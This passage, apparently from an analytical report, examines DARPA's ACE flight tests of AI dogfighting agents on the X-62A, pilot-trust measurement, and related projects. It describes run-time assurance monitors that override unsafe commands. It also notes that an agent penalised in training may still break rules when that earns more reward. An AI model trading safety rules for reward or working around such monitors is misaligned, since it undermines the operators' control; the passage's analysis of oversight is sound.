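ACE shared the first flights, between 1 and 16 December 2022, with the Air Force Research Laboratory's own project, Autonomous Air Combat Operations. The laboratory counts 12 flights, and The Debrief reports more than 17 hours in the air. The laboratory's agents fought beyond visual range, while ACE's agents dogfought. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL each supplied an agent for ACE. Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes, so on several occasions the two projects flew their tests within hours of each other.

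The opponents and weapons were all simulated, but the agents had to handle a real airframe and engine and stay inside the real boundaries of the test range. The flights therefore tested whether an agent could control a fighter through hard manoeuvres, not how it would cope with a live opponent.

Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences" from the results in simulation. DARPA did not say what the differences were. Even small ones could matter, because an agent issues commands many times a second and each error changes the situation the agent faces next. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, Lockheed Martin had found that rounding differences of about one part in a million, much smaller than the differences between a real jet and its model, could turn a win into a loss.

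To correct this, the team fed measurements from each flight back into the simulator and retrained the agents. Gray told the Associated Press that until an agent has flown, "it's all guesswork". But after all 21 flights, Hefron still listed the gap between simulated and real tests among the lessons learned, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

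### Giving the agents rules

The AlphaDogfight agents had almost no rules beyond staying above the hard deck. Before an agent could fly against a person, it had to follow the rules that protect pilots in training. DARPA, quoted in FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, divided these into safety and ethical requirements. The safety requirements were to stay within the aircraft's speed and force limits and to avoid the ground and other aircraft. The ethical requirements covered combat training rules, the zones in which a weapon may be used, and a clear line of fire.

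DARPA has said little about how its contractors turned each rule into software, but there are two common methods. One is to deduct reward during training whenever the agent breaks a rule, much as Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent lost points for flying too low. This makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, because an agent may still earn more reward overall by breaking a rule if that helps it win.

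The other method, run-time assurance, uses a separate monitor to check each of the agent's commands before it reaches the aircraft and override any that would be unsafe. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls it the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, because nobody can yet prove in advance how a neural network will behave. Air forces already use a simple form of it, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which contains no machine learning and takes over when a human pilot is about to hit the ground.

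One way to build such a monitor uses a "control barrier function", a number *h* that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. In the simplest version, the monitor accepts a command only if

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* · *h*

where *α* is a constant that sets how quickly the aircraft may use up its margin. Suppose that *h* is the distance to the edge of the permitted airspace and *α* is 0.1 per second. At 10,000 feet from the edge, the jet may approach it at up to 1,000 feet per second. At 1,000 feet, it may approach at only 100 feet per second. A fighter cannot fly that slowly, so it has to turn until most of its motion is along the boundary. Turning takes room, and a practical monitor therefore also predicts where an emergency manoeuvre would take the aircraft, and steps in while that manoeuvre would still work.

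*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tried this approach in simulation, on a model of the X-62A based on flight data. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the simulated jet towards another aircraft, and the monitor had to steer it clear. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* then tested the method in flight on the X-62A itself. The monitor completed all 14 test points over a week of flying, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. These flights are good evidence for the monitor, but because a person was giving the commands, they do not show how it would work with a learned agent that keeps pushing against the limits.

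Distance to the ground or to another aircraft is easy to express as a margin. A clear line of fire is harder, because the software needs data on every aircraft that might be in the way, including whose side it is on. Engineers can supply this information on a test range, but obtaining it in a war may be the hardest part of following the rule.

DARPA reported that the agents did not break the training rules in the 2023 tests. FLYING concluded from this that the software flew as safely as a human pilot. That conclusion is too strong, because human pilots also nearly always follow the rules, and the difference between a safe pilot and an unsafe one may only show over hundreds of flights.

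Valpiani nevertheless told Defense One that trust in ACE meant "compliance with these well-codified norms", along with achieving the objectives of the fight. That definition describes the software's trustworthiness rather than the pilot's trust in it, so an agent could satisfy it completely while the pilot on board watched its every move.

### September 2023: a human opponent

After more flights in April 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in September. The fights lasted about two weeks. Defense News (2024) reports that the agents began with defensive flying, to build confidence that they were safe, and then moved to attacking. In some fights the X-62A started at a disadvantage. Two pilots sat in its cockpit to monitor the systems and switch between agents.

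The most demanding fights were head-on. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This was probably their closing speed, with each flying at about half of it. At that closing speed, jets 2,000 feet apart would meet in a little over a second.

Still, 2,000 feet is four times the minimum separation in training, and Falco had passed far closer to its simulated opponents. The training rules also exclude the head-on shot that Falco used to win the AlphaDogfight Trials. If the agents followed those rules, as DARPA says they did, the flights tested a more conventional kind of dogfighting, which Falco had needed less, and could not show whether its best tactic works in a real aircraft.

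The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, often overnight, over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Valpiani said they had loaded new software while the jet waited to take off and had switched between versions of an agent in the air. Aircraft software rarely changes this quickly. Because of the changes, the 21 flights did not all test the same AI pilot.

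The agents probably still had much better information than they would have in combat. Daigle (2024) reports that both jets carried equipment from the company Cubic that supplied precise data on time, position and motion. An enemy would not supply this data, so Venable's objection to the simulated fights, that the computer did the observing for the agent, also applies to much of the real flying. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A's tests still lacked real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents.

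### The missing score

DARPA and the Air Force announced the dogfights in April 2024 but refused to say who had won, citing national security. Hefron added that the question missed the purpose of the flights, which was to show that agents could be tested safely in air combat.

He had a point, because some fights began with the X-62A at a disadvantage, and a human pilot in that position would often lose as well. The agents also changed from flight to flight. A win-loss ratio would mean little unless DARPA also published the starting positions and which version of the agent flew each fight.

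Without published results, though, the flights are not evidence that software can beat a human pilot in a real aircraft. Officials said only that the agents "performed well". In May 2024 the Associated Press reported that some versions tested on the X-62A were already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat, but it did not give the number of fights or make clear whether the wins came in the air or in a simulator. DARPA and the Air Force do not appear to have released a score since. The 5–0 simulator result against Banger remains the best-documented contest between one of ACE's agents and a fighter pilot.

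Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reported Valpiani's statement that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning for flight. A certifying authority normally wants to know how a system will respond in each situation, but Valpiani had told Prince that a learned algorithm given the same task twice might do two completely different things.

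### The Air Force secretary's flight

On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A, with a safety pilot behind him. The Air Force let the Associated Press and NBC watch, on condition that they report nothing until the flight ended. The fullest account is the Associated Press report *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

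The flight lasted about an hour. The X-62A manoeuvred at more than 550 miles per hour and subjected Kendall to five times the force of gravity. It flew almost nose to nose with a crewed F-16, and the two came within 1,000 feet of each other, half the closest distance reported for September. Each aircraft twisted and looped, trying to force the other into a vulnerable position. Kendall climbed out grinning and said he had seen enough to trust the still-learning software to decide whether to launch weapons in war. He also said that people would always oversee the use of weapons, and that not having the technology would be a security risk.

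The Air Force published two accounts by Hatch and Kozaitis that differ on how much of the flying the agents did. *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* says that neither man touched the controls "throughout several test runs", while *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* says that nobody touched them during "the entire test flight". The narrower claim is more plausible, because in a later project on the same aircraft the crew took off by hand and gave the agent control once airborne.

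Kendall's remark about weapons went beyond what the flight tested. The agents showed him that they could manoeuvre against a known opponent on a test range, but they did not have to judge whether an aircraft was hostile or whether destroying it was worth the risk to others. Under ACE's division of labour, the pilot chooses the target and weapon.

His assurance about oversight also leaves open whether a person would approve each shot or only set the rules beforehand and watch the software apply them. When the chance to fire lasts a second or two, a pilot who must approve every shot will miss some, while one who has approved them in advance may be unable to stop a mistake.

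The Associated Press reported Kendall's remarks alongside a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross about "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". The committee called autonomous weapons an immediate cause of concern requiring an urgent international response. Arms control experts and humanitarian groups want tighter restrictions for the same reason. The warning was about autonomous weapons in general rather than this flight, but it applies to a step that Kendall skipped, because someone could accept everything the X-62A did that day and still object to letting it decide whom to kill.

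The flight is weak evidence of trust. Kendall was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft, and the Associated Press reported that he had come to Edwards partly to show public confidence in the technology. His lack of apprehension may have reflected faith in the safety pilot who sat behind him and in the safety trips, which would have caught many errors before either man noticed them. Nobody measured his attention or gave him a battle to manage, so he could spend the hour watching the software fly.

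Hefron's impression deserves more weight, because he had flown with students and could compare the two. He told Aerospace America that riding with an agent "wasn't terribly different" from a training flight, since an instructor does not always know what a student is thinking. He meant this to be reassuring, but an instructor watches the student closely and stays ready to take over, and a battle manager is not supposed to have to do either.

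### Counting disengagements

The Air Force's best argument for the agents' reliability is that the safety pilots never had to intervene. Kohler said specifically that nobody on board needed the safety switch "at any point during the dogfights". Defense News and Aerospace America reported more broadly that the pilots never had to take over.

The narrow version does not rule out safety trips, which disengage the agent and give the pilot control without anyone touching the switch. If any occurred in the dogfights, the broader version is wrong. DARPA and the Air Force do not appear to have published the number of trips. Kohler's statement also covers only the dogfights, and it is unclear how many of the 21 flights included one. Defense News includes the September fights in the 21, but Air & Space Forces Magazine says the 21 flights came before them.

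Suppose, generously, that all 21 flights passed without a disengagement of any kind. The method used earlier for Falco's five wins gives an upper limit on the chance of a disengagement in any one flight:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

Even a perfect record would therefore be consistent with a disengagement in more than one flight in eight. The bound depends heavily on how many flights count:

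| Flights in a row without a disengagement | Disengagement rate still possible (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 10, if only ten of the 21 included a dogfight | 26% |
| 21, the whole series | 13% |
| 45, adding the two dozen or so later flights that the Associated Press mentioned | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

These figures are based on the assumption that every flight carried the same risk. The risk almost certainly varied, because engineers changed thousands of lines of software between flights. The latest version may have been much safer than the first, or a late change may have introduced a fault that the few remaining flights did not reveal.

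Javorsek had raised the problem before the first flight, in a September 2022 talk on how to test such software. By then he had left ACE to lead operational testing of the F-35. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), the slides from the talk, compares the Air Force with companies that develop self-driving cars. These companies judge their progress largely by "miles per disengagement", the average distance a car covers before a person has to take over. By January 2020 Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads, and it was one of 36 companies testing in California. Javorsek estimated that the car industry would need 20 years, thousands of vehicles and hundreds of millions of miles to get from partial to full automation. The Air Force was trying to make the same transition with one aircraft and very few flight hours, with two L-39s still to come.

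He cited 275 million miles as the distance needed to prove that a self-driving car is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The figure comes from the same kind of calculation as the one above. American drivers have roughly 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal accident to establish, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher.

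The figure therefore concerns deaths, although Javorsek used it in an argument about disengagements. Disengagements are far more common, so a programme can measure them with much less driving or flying. Showing that agents crash no more often than pilots would take far longer. If crewed fighters crashed, say, twice in every 100,000 flight hours, the agents would have to fly about 150,000 hours without a crash, whereas the December 2022 flights totalled 17 hours.

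Counting disengagements has weaknesses of its own. An agent can log more hours per disengagement by cruising between fights, just as a self-driving car can by staying on quiet roads. Tighter safety limits cause more disengagements even if the agent flies no worse, and a pilot may switch off an agent out of distrust when nothing is wrong with it. Hours per disengagement would be informative only if the Air Force also reported what the aircraft was doing and who or what ended the run.

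Javorsek wanted the Air Force to convert whole squadrons of crewed aircraft to test autonomy, and to record thousands of hours with a person supervising. He also wanted pilots to start with modest aids. His examples included the ground collision avoidance system and Death Claw, software that kept the gun's aiming mark on the target. The Test Pilot School had flown Death Claw on this same F-16 in 2017. Before relying on software for everything, pilots would get used to it doing one job well. He noted in his slides that distance alone was not enough, because operators also had to work with a system before they would trust it. That experience is difficult to provide with a single aircraft whose crews are mostly test pilots.

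### Have Remy: dodging missiles

Flights after ACE's first dogfights expanded the agents' abilities. In 2025 graduating students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train agents to evade missiles. The Air Force flight-tested it that autumn, and Lockheed disclosed it on 23 February 2026. The Aviationist reports that the tests covered more than 100 test points and were the first time a Lockheed agent had directly controlled the X-62A.

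Have Remy was mainly an attempt to deal with the gap between simulation and flight. Its engineers trained the agents in many simplified simulators with randomly varied conditions, rather than trying to build one perfect simulator. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that agents that had learned to cope with all those variations should also cope with the real aircraft, provided reality fell within their range. Lockheed developed dozens of agents this way. The best moved up to more detailed simulations, and at least five of them were tested in about half a dozen flights.

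Once in the air, the crew picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent manoeuvred against a simulated missile until it escaped, was hit or exceeded the safety limits. The crew then took over. Participants said the agents' skills carried over from simulation to flight, but they gave no success rate and noted that some missiles were impossible to escape. Have Remy is therefore better evidence for the training method than for the agents' skill.

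Flying with an AI agent could be uncomfortable for the crew. To turn left, a pilot would normally bank left and pull, but in one run the agent banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats in a long outside turn that ended in a dive. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that some of the agents' moves did not resemble any missile evasion technique he knew. Wang, in the front seat, called one flight "extremely nauseating".

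An uncrewed aircraft could fly like that without troubling anyone. But ACE also wanted software to fly the battle manager's own jet, and a person who has just been thrown against the straps is in a poor state to choose targets for several other aircraft. Wang found the experience difficult even though he only had to observe. Developers could restrict the agent to movements that its passenger can anticipate and tolerate, but this would rule out some manoeuvres that might have saved the jet and its passenger.

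### Have Heat: a target the aircraft could see

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School and Lockheed began to remove another limit, the agents' reliance on perfect information. For the project, Have Heat, they fitted the X-62A with a Legion Pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft. The pod tracked a real T-38 jet, and an agent used the data to fly into position for an intercept. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the company and the school integrated the agents and tested them on the ground in only three months.

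New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that real sensor data is noisy and incomplete, and that engineers had used simulated data until then to study one problem at a time. Have Heat showed that an agent could act on what its own aircraft detected, which answers part of Venable's objection.

An intercept ends with the fighter in a good position to attack, which is roughly where a dogfight starts, so the harder part remains. Lockheed did not claim that the T-38 fought back or tried to escape, and neither Lockheed nor the Air Force has published how many attempts failed. A heat sensor measures a target's direction well but its distance less well, and it does not readily show which way the target's nose is turning, the cue Venable had stressed.

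Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, writes that a parallel project, Have Holidays, put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested stronger safety rules, which were meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its operator. The X-62A is due to receive a radar next, along with more computing power and modern data links. The radar would let an agent measure distance directly, but its transmissions would also reveal the aircraft's presence.

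### More aircraft

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was controlling another F-16 besides the X-62A, in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of six that the Air Force is converting under a programme called VENOM, which began as part of ACE. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot uses a switch to change between human and software control.

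VENOM partly provides what Javorsek asked for. Six aircraft can gather flight hours much faster than one, and since they started as ordinary F-16s, the Air Force could in principle convert more. Six is still far short of full squadrons. The aircraft may also lack some of the X-62A's protection, which Gray credited with keeping the tests safe, so the Air Force will probably fly them cautiously at first.

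DARPA intends to use the converted jets in a successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which focuses on fights beyond visual range among several aircraft. It expects that work to help make it possible for pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. For now, pilots in the VENOM jets, like those in the X-62A, monitor the agent from the cockpit and stay ready to take the controls.

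## Measuring pilot trust in a simulator

Pilots whose job is to monitor an agent will watch it closely whether or not they trust it. To measure their trust, researchers have to give them other work during the dogfight and see how often they turn their attention back to the flying. SoarTech, ACE's contractor for trust, began doing this in a simulator as part of a project it called ACE-TRUST.

In Nextgov's *Critical Update* (2021), Javorsek compared working with an agent to riding a horse. He said new riders often think of the horse as "basically just a biological motorcycle", when they are working with another mind. A pilot's trust in an agent might change as quickly as a rider's confidence in a horse, which can change with every fence. ACE researchers wanted to track that trust during the fight.

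### What can stand in for an attitude

Most researchers measure trust in automation with questionnaires. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that many of these mix up trust as an attitude with the intention to rely on something. The two can differ, as when a pilot in a bad position doubts the agent but leaves it on because he or she expects to do worse without it.

Timing is a bigger problem. A pilot who fills in a form after landing gives one answer for the whole fight, though the agent may have flown well for two minutes and badly for ten seconds. The result of the fight probably influences that answer too. Stopping the dogfight to ask questions would disrupt the behaviour the researchers want to observe. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, consider such questions too intrusive for practical use. SoarTech also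 wanted its display to respond to the pilot's trust, so it needed to measure trust while the pilot could still act on what the display showed.

No sensor can detect an attitude directly. Researchers have to infer it from what the pilot does and how the pilot's body reacts, and every available signal has more than one possible cause:

| Signal | Why it may indicate low trust | What else could cause it |
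|---|---|---|
| Taking over the controls | The pilot expects to fly better than the agent | Habit, or a wish to fly |
| Slow work on the other task | The pilot is busy watching the dogfight | The other task is difficult |
| Frequent glances at the opponent | The pilot is checking on the agent | The pilot needs the opponent's position to plan the wider battle |
| Faster heartbeat | The pilot fears what the agent will do next | Excitement or physical effort |
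| Higher skin conductance, from sweating | The pilot is under stress | Heat or mental effort |

A pilot taking over is the clearest of these signals, but it is still ambiguous. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that trust and reliance usually rise together, though the strength of the link varies widely, and that workload and risk also affect whether people use automation. The link appears to strengthen as the autonomy becomes more complex and the situation less familiar, which is encouraging for ACE. However, many pilots might never touch the controls during a short fight, and the absence of a takeover would not show whether a pilot trusted the autonomy or was just busy.

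Performance on the other task can provide a more continuous measure. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, people doing two tasks usually respond faster on the second when they trust the system handling the first. The review also associates lower skin conductance with greater trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, however, calls skin conductance and heart-rate measures exploratory and recommends combining them with better-established ones. It says they will probably never correlate more than moderately with trust. A correlation of 0.5, which many researchers would call moderate, leaves three quarters of the variation in trust unexplained.

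Gaze is more useful to ACE than either. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* examines whether eye movements can distinguish over-trust, under-trust and calibrated trust in people supervising automation. Even if eye movements turn out to be a poor guide to trust, they show fairly directly whether the pilot is watching the dogfight or managing the battle. Javorsek proposed tracking the pilot's eyes from the helmet to measure how the pilot divided attention between the two.

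### The testbed

Glenn Taylor presented SoarTech's work at a defence industry conference in June 2022. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes the simulator that the company built. The pilot wore a commercial virtual-reality headset and supervised the agent, which flew the dogfight unless the pilot took over. The pilot also did a mission manager task, a non-flying task that stood in for battle management.

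The headset showed speed, altitude and heading, as a fighter pilot's helmet display does, and marked the direction of aircraft that were out of view. A filled triangle meant a hostile aircraft, an empty triangle an unknown one and a half-circle a friendly one. A ring in the middle was orange while the agent was flying and green under manual control. The pilot could see this information wherever he or she looked, but it left little room for anything about the agent.

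SoarTech wanted the system to work as a continuous loop with three parts:

1. **Measure the pilot's trust** from sensors and behaviour, such as heart rate, eye movements, takeovers and attention to the other task.
2. **Assess the agent's trustworthiness** in the current situation, using its past performance in similar ones.
3. **Compare the two and adjust the display** to correct any mismatch.

Suppose the agent has let the opponent get behind it while the pilot is assigning targets to drones and has not looked up for ten seconds. The pilot's behaviour suggests high trust. If the agent has lost most of its past fights from that position, that trust is probably too high, and the display should draw the pilot's attention to the dogfight. The pilot can then take over or decide that the agent is still the better choice.

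Taylor notes that engineers can also respond to miscalibrated trust by changing how the AI behaves. For example, an agent might fly more gently when its pilot is nervous. SoarTech worked on the display instead. That was probably the better choice for a dogfight, because an agent that gave up a strong manoeuvre to reassure its pilot could lose.

It is unclear how much of the loop SoarTech completed. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that in Phase 1 the company measured and modelled pilots' trust and tested a display of the agent's trustworthiness. "The next step" was to compare the pilots' trust with the agent's abilities and then correct that trust. The early findings Taylor gave seven months later were about the display, so they do not show that a complete loop improved pilots' trust.

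SoarTech has not published its model of trust in any detail either. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* says that researchers had yet to use bodily signals to model how trust changes in people who supervise a system and step in only when necessary, as the battle manager does.

### When is trust wrong?

To compare the pilot's trust with the agent's abilities, SoarTech needed a rule for deciding when they were mismatched. It took one from Okamura and Yamada, who use three probabilities:

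- *P*trust is the person's estimate of the agent's chance of success.
- *P*man is the person's own chance of success, flying manually.
- *P*auto is the agent's actual chance of success.

The obvious definition of over-trust is *P*trust > *P*auto, meaning that the person thinks the agent is better than it is. But nobody can read *P*trust off a sensor as a number. It is much easier to see whether the person leaves the agent on, and people generally do so when they expect it to do better than they would. Okamura and Yamada therefore bring in the person's own ability. In the version Taylor gives:

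over-trust: *P*trust > *P*man and *P*man > *P*auto

under-trust: *P*trust < *P*man and *P*man < *P*auto

Under this rule a pilot over-trusts the agent when he or she rates its chances above the pilot's own, although the pilot would actually do better. Three examples show how it works:

| *P*trust | *P*man | *P*auto | Whom the pilot lets fly | Who should fly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Agent | Pilot | Over-trust |
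| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Pilot | Agent | Under-trust |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Agent | Agent | No error under the rule |

In each of the first two rows, the pilot's choice lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. In the third, the pilot overrates the agent by 15 points, but the agent should fly anyway, so the mistake does not lower the chance of success for the moment. A warning would only distract the pilot from the battle.

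The mistake could still have serious consequences. If the opponent gains an advantage and *P*auto drops to 0.5, the pilot should take over, but a pilot who believed the figure was 0.95 has to lower that estimate a long way before doing so. This pilot also expects the agent to fail one time in twenty, when it really fails one time in five, and will probably check on it too rarely. The rule covers only the choice between leaving the agent on and switching it off, but a battle manager also has to choose how often to check on it, and the size of the error matters for that choice.

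SoarTech's simplified rule could hide another kind of mistake. Okamura and Yamada compare *P*trust with what people believe about their own ability, which may be wrong. Suppose a pilot correctly puts the agent's chance of success at 0.8, but believes his own is 0.9 when it is really 0.6. He will take over, and the original rule counts this as under-trust. Under Taylor's version, this is not an error, because *P*trust (0.8) is higher than *P*man (0.6). The pilot judges the agent correctly but overrates himself, so praising the agent would not help much.

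*P*man is also hard to estimate for a battle manager. A pilot who has been flying the whole fight might have a 0.6 chance of winning, but one who looks up from another task in the middle of a hard turn probably has a lower chance. And while the pilot flies, nobody is managing the drones. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying *P*man by a factor, *γ*, that represents how inclined a person is to do the main task by hand, with a value below 1 for someone who would rather continue with a second task. With *γ* at 0.5, the pilot's 0.6 in the first row of the table becomes 0.3, which is below the agent's 0.4, so relying on the agent no longer counts as over-trust. The result therefore depends on how much the wider battle is worth, which the three probabilities in Taylor's rule do not include.

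### An experiment with potholes

Okamura and Yamada tested their method on a much calmer task than a dogfight. They recruited 194 people online to fly a simulated drone along a road and look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% once a thunderstorm began. The researchers had told participants that people who inspected the pictures themselves were right 75% of the time on average, and an indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

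Participants who kept choosing automatic inspection in the storm were over-trusting the drone. Four of the five groups then each received a different cue. The results cover the 116 people who completed enough checkpoints. The other 78 had steered the drone off the route.

| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
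| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The group without a cue barely changed its behaviour, despite the thunder and an indicator showing that the drone had become unreliable. The written message saying that the choice might not be a good idea worked best. Okamura and Yamada suggest this was because it mentioned the choice people had to make, while the other cues were only general warnings.

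The evidence that the cues improved results is weaker than the evidence that they changed behaviour. The differences in the last column could be due to chance. However, the group with the written message scored significantly better than the group without a cue on a statistical measure of how well people and drone together told potholes from clear road.

SoarTech took two guidelines from the experiment, to make a cue point towards the next action and to show it only when trust needs correcting. But Taylor also cites an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which a continuously updated display of a system's confidence improved calibration. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because participants in the pothole experiment had little time to learn what the indicator meant, less than a trained pilot would have.

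Okamura and Yamada tested only over-trust, and their method was slow by the standards of air combat. When a participant wrongly relied on the drone, the method issued a warning only if they had made the same mistake at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. In a dogfight, a pilot may be shot down after two bad decisions. The participants also made a clear choice at every checkpoint, whereas a pilot may leave the agent on without thinking about it.

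### Three cues for a pilot

SoarTech interviewed pilots to find out what they would want to know about an agent. The pilots named safety, performance and the state of the fight, and how each was changing. SoarTech designed one cue for each.

**The situation indicator** showed whether the agent assessed its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and which way the fight was moving. Pilots found it useful, probably because they already describe dogfights in these terms. It also let them compare the agent's assessment with their own. If the agent reported that it was on the offensive while an enemy sat behind it, the pilot could tell that it had misread the fight. Some pilots asked to see the indicator only when the agent was defensive, which agrees with Okamura and Yamada's advice to show cues only when necessary. But a pilot who sees no indicator then has to assume that the agent would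 have recognised trouble.

**The win estimate** was a single number giving the agent's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, so "W30: 75" meant a 75% chance. It was the display's measure of trustworthiness, and SoarTech wanted a separate assessor, not the agent, to produce it. Taylor reports that the estimate was hard to compute and had to be reliable to be useful.

The assessor bases its estimate on similar past fights, but no two dogfights are quite alike. Small differences in the aircraft's position, speed, height and direction can decide the outcome. The opponent's skill also matters, and in war nobody knows it beforehand. Checking the estimate takes many fights too. If the display showed a 75% chance of winning in 100 fights and the agent won 75 of them, the true rate could still be from about 67% to 83%. Each new version of the agent would make the old results less relevant, and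 ACE's engineers changed their agents constantly.

Taylor concluded that the estimate would probably have to combine an outside assessment with the agent's own. Some agents already produce something close to a self-assessment. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent, for example, had trained with a critic that estimated future reward. But future reward is not the same as the chance of winning, and a critic's estimates depend on the opponents used in training. An agent that assesses the fight wrongly may also be just as wrong about its chance of winning.

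Even a correct figure would leave out the risk of being shot down. A 75% chance of winning within 30 seconds could mean a 25% chance of being shot down, or a 25% chance that the fight goes on. A pilot should probably take over in the first case and carry on working in the second. The figure also doesn't measure how the pilot would do from the same position, and the three-probability rule depends on that comparison.

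**The manoeuvre warning** was meant to show the direction and strength of a turn some seconds before it happened, and to sound an alert if the expected g-forces passed a threshold. It was not fully working when pilots evaluated the display. SoarTech expected it to be more useful in real flight, where pilots would feel the g-forces. An agent's unexpected dive in the X-62A later made an engineer sick, and the warning would have been valuable to someone in that position.

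This cue was also hard to supply, because an agent that chooses its next control movement many times a second may not have a plan for the next three seconds. To predict the turn, engineers may have to simulate the agent's upcoming moves and guess what the opponent will do.

All three cues depended on information from the companies that built the agents, and Taylor found that different agents did not provide equivalent data. The agents' assessments of the fight could also change several times a second, so SoarTech had to slow the display to a rate a person could follow. Smoothing makes a number readable, but it also delays signs that the fight is going badly, and a delay of a second or two matters in a dogfight.

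### Raising trust or calibrating it

DARPA wanted ACE both to increase pilots' trust in the agent and to calibrate it. These aims are compatible as long as pilots trust the agent too little, which DARPA had some reason to expect, since pilots were being asked to give up a skill they had spent years learning. But Taylor warned that calibration sometimes means telling the user "to trust the system less", and called this counterintuitive.

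The two aims can favour different displays. Suppose a pilot decides 100 times whether to leave the agent on, and the agent is the better choice 70 times and the pilot 30 times. With an encouraging display, the pilot always leaves the agent on and is right 70 times. With an accurate display, the pilot leaves it on in 65 of the 70 cases that favour the agent and takes over in 25 of the other 30. The pilot is then right 90 times but uses the agent only 70 times. Judging the displays by how much pilots relied on the agent would therefore favour the encouraging one, even though it leads to fewer right choices.

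A rise in trust is an improvement only if trust was too low to begin with. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) report that trust and task performance both rose in their later flight tests of an attention system, and the rise in performance is more informative.

Even accurate warnings take the battle manager's attention away from the drones, and frequent ones would leave the pilot supervising the dogfight again. Taylor also cautioned that the display could damage trust in an agent that was flying well. A win estimate that jumped about for no visible reason might do this. If an agent needs many warnings, it makes sense to improve it before asking a pilot to manage a battle while it flies.

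### No danger and few numbers

SoarTech developed the system, tested it and now sells it. On its *TrustMATE* product page, the company advertises "a complete human-AI trust calibration solution" and lists dogfighting and battle management among its proven uses. Taylor's account is more modest, and more credible because he admits that one cue was hard to compute and another did not fully work. But he did not say how many pilots took part or how accurately the system estimated their trust, and he gave no comparison of their decisions with and without the cues. The pilots found the situation indicator "useful", but their opinion does not show that it helped them to take over at the right time.

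The product page also lists questionnaires and interviews among the system's inputs, along with performance, behaviour and bodily signals. SoarTech built its model of trust by machine learning, which usually requires examples where the correct answer is already known. If those answers came from the pilots' own ratings, the model learned to predict how pilots would rate their trust on a questionnaire. Such predictions would still be useful because the system could make them without interrupting the fight, but they would reproduce any flaws in the questionnaires.

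ACE held another simulator test, a "Trust Capstone", at the Test Pilot School in late January 2023. DARPA said the test would gauge "pilot-agent alignment", but did not define the phrase or give any results. It planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year.

The simulator posed no danger to pilots, and more pilots or better statistics would not have changed that. Trust matters when people have something to lose, and a pilot in a headset who trusts a bad agent loses only a simulated aircraft. When DARPA announced the programme, Defense One noted how hard it is to measure trust in experimental software "when death is on the line". Pilots may be more willing to leave the agent on in a simulator than in a real aircraft, and their heart rates may be lower while they do. They also do not feel the turns that would interrupt their other work in flight. The University of Iowa's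 Operator Performance Laboratory, one of SoarTech's partners, could expose pilots to those turns in its two-seat L-29 jets, which it had fitted with sensors to record their physical responses.

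## Measuring trust and attention in live flight

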